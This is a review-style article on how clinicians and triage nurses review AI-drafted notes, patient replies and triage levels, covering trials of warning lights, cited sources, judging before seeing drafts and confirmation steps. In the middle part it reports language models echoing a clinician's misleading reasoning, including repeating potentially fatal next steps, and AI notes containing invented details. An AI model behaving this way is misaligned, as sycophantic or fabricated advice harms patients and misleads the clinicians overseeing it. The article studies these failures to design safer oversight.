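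Reviewing doctors sent AMIE's message in 93% of scenarios, with or without edits. Across all three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read, most often the plan. Common edits were adding a test or sending the patient to more urgent care. They also shortened AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis.

Despite this work, the edits produced no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. Based on the published percentages, edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. Edits improved the human groups' diagnoses in 12 and 10 scenarios. A reviewer has more to correct in a weaker draft, while most of what she changes in a strong one was already right. The same effect makes overrides harmful in the formula for joint accuracy.

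Another possible explanation, from Vedadi and colleagues, is that the raters disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note should contain, since some reviewers edited for the patient, some for the next doctor and some for billing. Such disagreement could hide real improvements in the notes, but it explains less well why diagnoses got worse more often than better.

Reviewers did better with invented facts. The researchers report that doctors consistently corrected the false details in the notes, but give no catch rate. This may be because a doctor can check a false detail against the transcript, but has only her own opinion to judge a debatable diagnosis by.

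The study cannot show how often reviewers miss a dangerous error, because the researchers planted none. It also probably underestimates the human groups, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge, because clinicians rarely take histories by text or withhold advice while doing so. All the reviewers were doctors, and nurse practitioners only took histories.

Reviewing still took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for full text consultations in an earlier AMIE study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on AMIE's notes than on the human groups' notes, probably because AMIE wrote more. In interviews, they said reviewing took considerable effort.

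### What editing costs

A hospital that buys a drafting tool to save time has a reason to want fast reviews. The time saved depends on how much clinicians have to edit the drafts. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of editing in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at Dartmouth. They trained models on about 144,000 conversations and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages each.

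No clinician edited the drafts. A language model compared each one with a reply that a clinician had written, and measured precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The score combines the two:

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing what good replies contain, had an average precision of 0.20 and recall of 0.43. A clinician would have to delete about four-fifths of such a draft and write more than half of the reply. Its average score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing. That estimate assumes that deleting a sentence is as much work as writing one, and it leaves out the time spent reading.

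A low score does not always mean a bad draft. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, no better than the best models' drafts. Much of the predicted editing therefore comes from clinicians answering the same message differently.

One difference between models and clinicians is more serious for triage. The table shows how often replies contained certain elements, averaged over the three test sets. The three models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and the table shows results before and after training meant to make their drafts more like clinicians' replies.

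| Share of replies that | Clinicians | Models, untrained | Models, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Ask about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Give a medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Propose tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The untrained models gave answers where clinicians often asked questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and the doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. To make that change, a reviewer has to think of a question that the draft doesn't hint at. The trained models asked questions far more often, so training can reduce this fault, but a clinician would still have to judge whether the question was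 the right one.

Dartmouth's article suggests that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies, but the researchers did not time anyone. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors edit less than 30% of the content. By the study's measure, even the best models' drafts need much more editing than that.

Evidence from working clinics is also mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 American studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

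*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several pilots. In one by Garcia and colleagues, clinicians used 20% of drafts and spent no less time reading or writing, although they reported a lower workload. In another, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts took longer to read messages, replied no faster and sent longer replies.

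*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff unnecessary reading. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds on replies, but notes that reviewing and editing them might cancel out the saving.

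Clinicians in these pilots seemed to rely on drafts far less than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, while Biro's doctors sent 35% to 45% of even the faulty drafts unchanged. One likely reason is that clinicians in the pilots could ignore a draft and write their own reply, whereas the experiment asked doctors to review every draft. A triage tool that requires a nurse to confirm each level would be closer to the experiment, so the low use of drafts in the pilots is weak evidence that nurses would avoid overreliance when confirmation is mandatory.

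Drafts may not stay this unpopular. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from Epic, a widely used record system, with drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that the researchers' own institution managed. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 selected messages without knowing the source. Average quality was 2.95 out of 5 for Epic and 4.27 and 4.39 for the other two, whose drafts the clinicians expected to edit much less. The researchers did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. If clinicians come to accept most drafts, they may become less vigilant here too.

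### Nurses as reviewers

None of these experiments measured how often nurses catch errors in a summary or a draft reply. The data researchers have collected from nurses are mostly opinions. In a pilot by English and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues review, 12 nurses, 14 medical assistants, and 93 doctors and other practitioners tried the draft replies. The nurses were the most likely to recommend the tool, and more than 90% of them believed it improved efficiency, empathy and tone.

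Nurses may also save more time than other clinicians by using AI drafts. *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (Hao, 2024) estimates that a system based on GPT-4 would save nurses 5.2 minutes per message and other clinicians 2.4. Four nurses helped grade the system's replies. The estimates are not based on timing nurses at work, but people who expect to save more time by accepting a draft have a stronger incentive to accept it.

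In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, 17 nurses joined 27 doctors for a follow-up period, and the share of drafts used rose from 17.5% to 35.8%. The published summary does not report nurses' and doctors' use separately. If nurses did use more of the drafts, the drafts may have suited the routine questions nurses often answer, or nurses may have been less critical of them. The nurses' good opinion of the tool does not show which explanation is right, since the doctors who missed two-thirds of the errors in Biro and colleagues' experiment also liked and trusted the drafts.

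## Experiments on interface design and confirmation steps

Most reviewers in the experiments described so far saw finished advice with no indication of which parts might be wrong. Designers could flag likely errors, hide the advice until nurses have made their own judgement, or require more than one click to accept it. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly on doctors using written cases.

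### Warning lights

After their trial of doctors trained in AI literacy, Qazi and colleagues ran another to test whether a warning would help. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with the same kind of training to two groups. All the doctors worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

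Three language models produced the rating: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice being rated. Under the plan that Qazi and colleagues registered, each model gave a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The rating was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

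Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The scores therefore measure reasoning and do not show how many more planted errors the doctors caught. The warnings also combined the accuracy figure and the light, so either cue might account for most of the difference.

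The light is only useful if the rating models give wrong advice low ratings. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, 95% and 55%. The average is 82% and the light is orange, despite the one low rating. If all three models make the same mistake and rate the recommendation at 95%, the light is also orange. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, note a related problem in systems where several models discuss a case: pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. A designer could display the lowest rating instead of the average, but this would cause more false alarms.

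Testing with planted errors probably understates this problem. Qazi and colleagues added the errors to the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it might never have made. In ordinary use it would be checking its own mistakes, which it is more likely to accept.

In triage, the rating models could also make the same error because they read the same source. If all three read the summary that omits the jaw pain in the invented case, none of them can detect the omission. Comparing the summary with the patient's original answers would be a more independent check than adding a fourth model.

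Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which made a red light unusually informative. If the light turns red for 70% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones, and half the drafts are wrong, seven in eight red lights are correct. If only 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the light turns red for 35 wrong drafts and 95 correct ones, so nearly three-quarters of red lights are false alarms. The other 15 wrong drafts get an orange or green light, and the nurse may read them less carefully than if there were no light. At that rate, a nurse with 60 drafts in a shift would see about eight red lights, which would take eight minutes to check at a minute each. The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health uses traffic-light alerts with real patients, where errors are less frequent than in this trial.

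### Sources beside the answer

A language model can also show the passages its answer is based on. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 doctors from 21 countries who see patients with skin conditions. Their system, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then answers with the relevant passages attached. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported the answer, and finally kept or changed the original choice.

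Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%, matching the less deferential of the two patterns in the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients. The more deferential pattern matches the cases in which the doctor thought that a source supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
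|---|---|---|
| Doctor first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors gave up a correct judgement in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, and in two of 25 when it didn't. The groups are very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

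The researchers also did not randomly assign how well the sources supported CORA's answers. Doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The rating would then partly reflect the doctor's change of mind rather than cause it. The trial had no group that saw answers without sources and no group that reconsidered its own answers without help, so it cannot show how much of the overall gain came from the sources. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the source separately.

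Ignoring the sources would also be a mistake. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Still, a supporting source is a poor reason to abandon one's own judgement in a particular case.

The published counts also show that the doctors were more likely to be wrong on questions that CORA got wrong. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors had already been wrong on their own in 44 of those (48%). When CORA was right, the doctors had been wrong on their own in 27% of decisions. CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answer every time.

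In triage, a source can be accurate without showing that the suggested level is right. A draft level of 4 for the woman with fatigue, nausea and an aching jaw could cite the Emergency Severity Index rule that a patient who needs one kind of resource is level 4. But that rule applies only after the nurse has answered no to question B, about high-risk situations. Chanda and colleagues suggest telling users when the search for sources was weak, and whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

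### Explanations

In a randomised study using written cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate this effect, despite earlier hopes that seeing a tool's reasons would help clinicians notice when they were bad. Bokov and colleagues review this study and another from 2023, by Umerenkov and colleagues. In the second study, explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

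*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation of a triage level seldom meets that condition. A nurse checking the statement "no high-risk features" has to look for high-risk features, which is the original task. A screen that shows the patient's complaints beside the summary and highlights any the summary omits, such as "aching jaw", would make checking much quicker than rereading everything, though none of the five studies tested a triage screen.

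*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) showed clinicians several kinds of AI information about treatment decisions. Any interface that mentioned a possible plan, even neutrally, could lead a clinician to consider it, whatever other information it showed. For one patient, every version mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid, and one participant changed the decision after seeing that option. Participants were surprised by some recommendations at first but then thought of new reasons to agree with them. In triage, a nurse who sees "level 4, low confidence" may likewise consider level 4 despite the low confidence.

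### Judging before seeing the draft

Cognitive forcing avoids this by making the user think first. Doctors had already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

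The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. A hospital cannot choose its triage nurses by that trait, and nurses who dislike a forced step may learn to click through it.

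Choosing a replacement for pasta is very different from triage, and a later clinical test was less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs performed especially poorly with participants low in need for cognition.

Time pressure may make it more important to judge a case before seeing the AI's suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, found that experts' judgements shifted towards the AI's predictions, and shifted further when time was short. By contrast, interruptions made no difference in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment.

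A fixed delay adds up in triage, since 30 seconds for each of 60 drafts is half an hour of a shift. Asking the nurse to record her own triage level before she sees the draft should take less time at an emergency desk, where she has already met the patient and only needs to enter a number. In an inbox, it would use up most of the time the draft was meant to save, since she would have to read the whole message before seeing any help.

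*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy American doctors worked on up to six complex written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis and could revise. The system could also show both groups a comparison of the two analyses, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

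Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. The final difference of about three points could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

This is weak evidence against judging first, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone averaged 87%. When advice is usually better than the doctor's own answer, being drawn towards it raises the average. The main reason for hiding a draft is to help doctors reject wrong advice, and the trial doesn't compare how often the two groups did so. After doctors had consulted the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%, which shows that a second opinion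 can do harm.

Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 seconds with it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who had departed from the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. Triage decisions take far less time than these cases, so these figures don't transfer directly to triage.

Asking a nurse for her judgement before she sees the AI's draft protects her correct answers, but may also make her defend her wrong ones. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A nurse who has recorded a triage level of 4 may likewise welcome an AI draft of 4 and distrust a draft of 2, even if the 2 is right.

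### When the model has seen the nurse's opinion

If the nurse judges first, the software can either withhold her answer from the model or include it in the prompt. Everett and colleagues' system included the doctor's answer and instructed the model to analyse the case independently, but the model did not always do so. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the AI had gone first.

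*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's stated reasoning. When the models saw an expert's reasoning, the share of runs that listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The share that listed at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

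When the stated reasoning omitted the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 model versions. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly changed for the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading reasoning also contained harmful next steps, which the models often repeated. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that doctors had judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. No clinicians took part in these runs, and developers have since released newer models, but the results varied so much between models that a hospital cannot assume misleading reasoning won't affect its own.

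In a confirmation step, a nurse can mistake a repetition of her own judgment for independent agreement. Suppose she thinks a woman with an aching jaw has a stomach bug and types "probable gastroenteritis, level 4" into the note. The model reads the note and drafts a level 4. The nurse takes this as a matching second opinion, although the model may have only repeated hers.

Among the hypothetical 1,000 patients, the less deferential nurse accepts 109 of the model's 170 corrections when there is no echo. If the model is given her level and repeats it in 30% of the cases where the two would have disagreed, it offers only 119 corrections, and she accepts 76. The model also contradicts her correct answers less often, which prevents about 13 errors. Overall, about 20 fewer patients get the right level, and joint accuracy falls from 86.7% to 84.7%.

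The model should produce its draft before it receives the nurse's triage level, and the software should show her the draft only after she has recorded that level. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* recommends recording both judgements independently before sharing either, but presents this as a hypothesis for testing.

Keeping the nurse's opinion out of the prompt is harder than hiding one number, because a triage note mixes observations with conclusions. The model needs the observation that a patient is grey and sweating, but not the nurse's suspicion of a stomach bug. Separate fields for observations and conclusions would help. Where they can't be separated, the prompt could present the nurse's view as uncertain. Lopez and colleagues found that this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while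 preserving the benefit of good reasoning. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, but a triage desk would have to pay for the extra runs and perhaps wait for them.

### What the nurse must do to accept

The nurse has to approve the draft however it reaches her, usually with one click. This takes almost no time, but Biro and colleagues' experiment shows that it can offer little protection.

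Requiring a reason adds a few seconds, and its effect depends on which choice requires one. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes earlier work in which doctors who had to justify exceptions to prescribing advice made fewer inappropriate prescriptions. The requirement helps when the advice is right. *Rationale and protocol for a cluster randomized pragmatic clinical trial*, a plan for increasing smoking treatment among cancer patients, deliberately uses the same asymmetry, letting doctors place a referral by acknowledging it but requiring a reason to decline.

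Triage software could ask nurses for a reason when they accept a low-urgency level instead of when they override it, so that disagreeing is no harder than accepting. They could select the finding that rules out a high-risk condition or type a few words. If each reason took 15 seconds, accepting 25 drafts of level 4 or 5 would add about six minutes to a shift. Nurses might soon settle on a stock phrase, so a trial would need to count errors caught instead of forms completed.

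Cenacchi and colleagues simulated a confirmation step. Their software presented AI assessments of depression and post-traumatic stress to simulated psychologists, which accepted, changed or deferred them according to programmed probabilities. Across 480,000 runs based on 276 interviews, the confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. However, the program converts an override into an acceptance when the override's probability falls below a set threshold, so the step could only raise acceptance. Higher acceptance also does not mean greater accuracy. The result is useful for testing software before a trial, but it is not evidence of how nurses would behave, because no people took part.

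A second nurse could review drafts that carry a low level, though none of the trials described above tested this. If each reviewer misses two-thirds of serious errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, and they miss them independently, both will miss 44% of them. If the second nurse reads the same summary and sees that a colleague has already approved it, they will together miss closer to two-thirds. She would therefore need to speak to the patient, or at least read the original answers, before seeing the level. Reviewing 25 low-level drafts at two minutes each would take 50 minutes of her shift.

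A hold takes less time because it stops only some drafts. The software would not record a level of 4 or 5 while a vital sign was outside the limits in question D, until the nurse had repeated the measurement or explained it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes a similar step for doctors, a diagnostic time-out when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's physiology. If three drafts in a shift triggered the hold and each took two minutes to resolve, the nurse would spend six minutes on them. The rule's main advantage is that it does not depend on the nurse's suspicion or the model's confidence. But it would have missed the woman in the invented case, whose heart rate of 92 was within the limits.

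Too many holds would cause trouble. Cenacchi and colleagues note that hard stops, which block the user completely, often lead to unsafe workarounds, and that clinicians learn to ignore frequent alerts. A nurse who cannot record a triage level of 4 because an anxious child's heart rate is high may enter a lower number to get past the screen. The hold would therefore need limits that suit the patient's age.

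In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in kidney medicine and obstetrics, senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising the AI's output, but participants as a whole reported a lower mental workload when using the AI. A hospital that asks nurses only whether a confirmation step feels burdensome could therefore underestimate how long it takes.

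### The designs compared

| Design | Participants | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and warning light (Qazi and colleagues) | 72 AI-trained doctors | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher | Rating models may share the error; half the cases had planted errors |
| Sources beside the answer (Chanda and colleagues) | 46 doctors | Accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%; 110 answers corrected, 23 lost | No group without sources; apparent support went with lower self-reliance |
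| Visual explanations (Jabbour and colleagues) | Clinicians with written cases | Did not eliminate the harm from biased advice | Not explanations written by a language model |
| Choosing first, waiting or asking for advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 laypeople | Less overreliance than with immediate explanations | Meal choices; most effective designs least liked |
| Three forcing designs for violence risk (cited in *AI Watchdog*) | 373 participants | Did not reduce bias from AI recommendations | Psychiatric risk, not triage |
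| AI as first or second opinion (Everett and colleagues) | 70 doctors | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second; could be chance | No planted errors |
| Showing the model a clinician's misleading view (Lopez and colleagues) | 21 versions of eight models | Correct diagnosis included 5.4 points less often | No clinicians took part |
| Extra confirmation step (Cenacchi and colleagues) | Simulated psychologists | Acceptance up 23% | Measures acceptance, not errors caught |
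| Reason for accepting a low level | Proposal | About 6 minutes a shift in the example | May become a stock phrase |
| Second nurse for low levels | Proposal | About 50 minutes a shift in the example | Adds little if she sees the same summary |
| Hold on low levels with abnormal vital signs | Proposal | About 6 minutes a shift in the example | Misses emergencies with normal vital signs |

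## Trials and observation of tools in use

Researchers can plant errors in written cases, but doing so in the drafts that nurses use for real patients would put those patients at risk. In a working clinic, they have to wait for the tool to make mistakes and then find them. Speed is easy to measure because record systems log times. Judging the accuracy of final decisions takes expert reviewers or information about what happened to the patients later. Serious harm is the hardest outcome to study because it is rare, so even a trial with thousands of patients may be too small to detect a difference.

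### A proposed level in three emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, studied triage nurses at three departments in the north-eastern United States before and after the departments introduced a tool that proposes an ESI level. The news report *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) notes that the tool is an older kind of machine-learning program, not a language model.

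*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic analysis using data from the same departments, describes how the program works. It estimates the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission from the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, complaint and medical problems. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the program proposes level 1 or 2. Otherwise it proposes 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the proposed level within seconds, with reasons in ordinary sentences. The reasons come from Shapley values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. The nurse says whether she agrees and enters her own level.

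The proposed levels are numbered like ESI's but assigned by a different rule. Suppose a young man with a suspected kidney stone needs blood tests, fluids and a scan, but will almost certainly go home afterwards. Under the ESI handbook, he is level 3 because of the number of resources he needs, while a tool based on his chance of admission might propose level 4. If a nurse overrides the 4, the software records a disagreement even though the nurse applied the handbook correctly.

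After the tool was introduced, nurses rated many more patients as less urgent. The shares of patients at triage levels 1 and 2 can be calculated from Levin and colleagues' counts for the other levels.

| Level assigned by the nurse | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses also became better at recognising patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, according to the news report. The share of patients rated in the top two urgency levels fell, so nurses were not simply rating everyone as more urgent. Together, these results suggest that nurses sorted patients better, if the two groups of patients were comparable.

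The median stay in the departments also fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and high-acuity patients went to critical care more than two hours sooner.

The evidence on harm is much weaker, because Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. A man with chest pain who was assigned level 4, sent home and died there the next day would not count as a critical care patient the nurse had missed. Chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients once nurses had the tool. This may have been an improvement, since much chest pain is harmless, but confirming that would require knowing what happened to those patients at home.

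### What else could have changed

For each department, the study compared the 180 days before the tool's introduction with the 180 days after it. These two periods always fall in different seasons. Departments introduced the tool between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023, and for a department that started on either of those dates, the study would be comparing mostly winter with mostly summer. For the earlier date, the "before" period would also include the Covid-19 winter of 2020–21. If summer patients are less ill on average, the share in levels 4 and 5 would have risen even without the tool.

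Taylor and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the periods and attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. New staff, a change in the number of free beds, or extra attention to triage while learning new software could all be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Following similar departments without the tool over the same months would have helped rule out most of these explanations.

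The departments also treated 9.6% more patients in the second period. Levin and colleagues assume that faster care made room for them, and their estimate of the financial benefit depends on that assumption. By their hospital accounting method, a crowded department could pay up to $66 per visit for a tool that made it 5% faster and still break even. If costs rise in step with the number of patients, the limit is $4.69 per visit. Neither calculation includes a cost for undertriaged patients, so a tool that saved time but missed more emergencies could still look profitable. The parent company of the tool's seller funded the analysis, and two of its authors work for that company's diagnostics business and are entitled to royalties.

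### Why agreement is hard to interpret

A hospital can't tell from a 90% acceptance rate alone whether a tool's advice is good or its nurses have stopped checking it. In an invented example, a tool gets 850 of 1,000 triage levels right, and two nurses each accept 900 of its proposals.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 840 | 765 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 60 | 135 |
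| Right proposals overridden | 10 | 85 |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 90 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Patients who get the right level | 930 | 780 |

The last row assumes that a nurse always picks the right level when she overrides a wrong one. Nurse A catches 60% of the tool's errors. Nurse B overrides right and wrong proposals at the same rate, as if at random, and does worse than the tool would alone.

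Agreement also does not show how the nurse reached her decision. A nurse who agrees with the tool's level 3 may have settled on it before looking at the screen, or may have had no opinion until she saw it. A rise in agreement over several months could mean that the tool has improved or that the nurses have become less watchful.

Taylor and colleagues learned more by comparing nurses who often agreed with the tool to nurses who seldom did. Those who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed always did worse. A nurse's triage levels differ from the tool's only when she overrides it, so overrides by the nurses who often agreed must generally have done more good than harm. This is some evidence that those nurses could tell good proposals from bad ones, though Taylor and colleagues point out that they may simply have been better at triage to begin with.

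On these measures, the nurses who rarely agreed with the proposals would have done better to accept them all, but then nobody would have checked for the few that put a patient in danger.

The nurses saw the proposed triage level before entering their own, so the study cannot measure relative self-reliance, which requires a judgement made before seeing the proposal. Neither Levin and colleagues nor the news report gives the number of wrong proposals that nurses accepted.

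Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York compared nurses' predictions with a model's on 46,912 visits to six emergency departments, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). The predictions were about admission rather than urgency. The nurses were right in 81.6% of cases and the model in 85.4%. Nurses predicted 64.8% of the admissions and the model 70.8%. Combining the two sets of predictions brought no improvement. The nurses and the model may have mostly missed the same patients, although a poor method of combining their predictions could produce the same result.

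### A model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, the clinician sees the patient and writes the record before a language model checks it for mistakes, which reverses the usual order of work. The tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o in both studies described here. Its users were clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year, and who deliver most primary care in Kenya. Unlike triage nurses, they decide on diagnoses, tests and treatment rather than an acuity level.

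*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which the model runs whenever the clinician finishes one of several parts of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears in a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

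Much of the work went into timing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Triage software could have the same problem if it raised an alert after the nurse had sent the patient to the waiting room. Penda also had to add the green tick, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

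For the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The tool ran in the background for the other half without showing alerts, so the researchers could count the ones those clinicians would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits over 11 weeks, including a settling-in period in the first month.

Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed a random sample of the records. In visits after the settling-in period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. The published figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%, compared with about 29% and 49% for clinicians with it.

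The reviewers judged the consultations only from the clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, notes averaged about 600 characters in the group that had it and 490 in the other group. A reviewer might record an error if a clinician asked about a symptom but did not write it down, so better notes could reduce the error count without changing the patient's care. This concern applies most to the largest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors. Reviewers also disagreed considerably about what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

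### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on the advice was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of some part of the record still produced a red alert. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so the clinicians who saw them were resolving hardly more of the problems. Some alerts were arriving late because the system was slow.

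Penda made the software faster and appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues. It also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among peers. The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Clinicians with AI Consult also began to avoid the problems in the first place. The share of their visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it.

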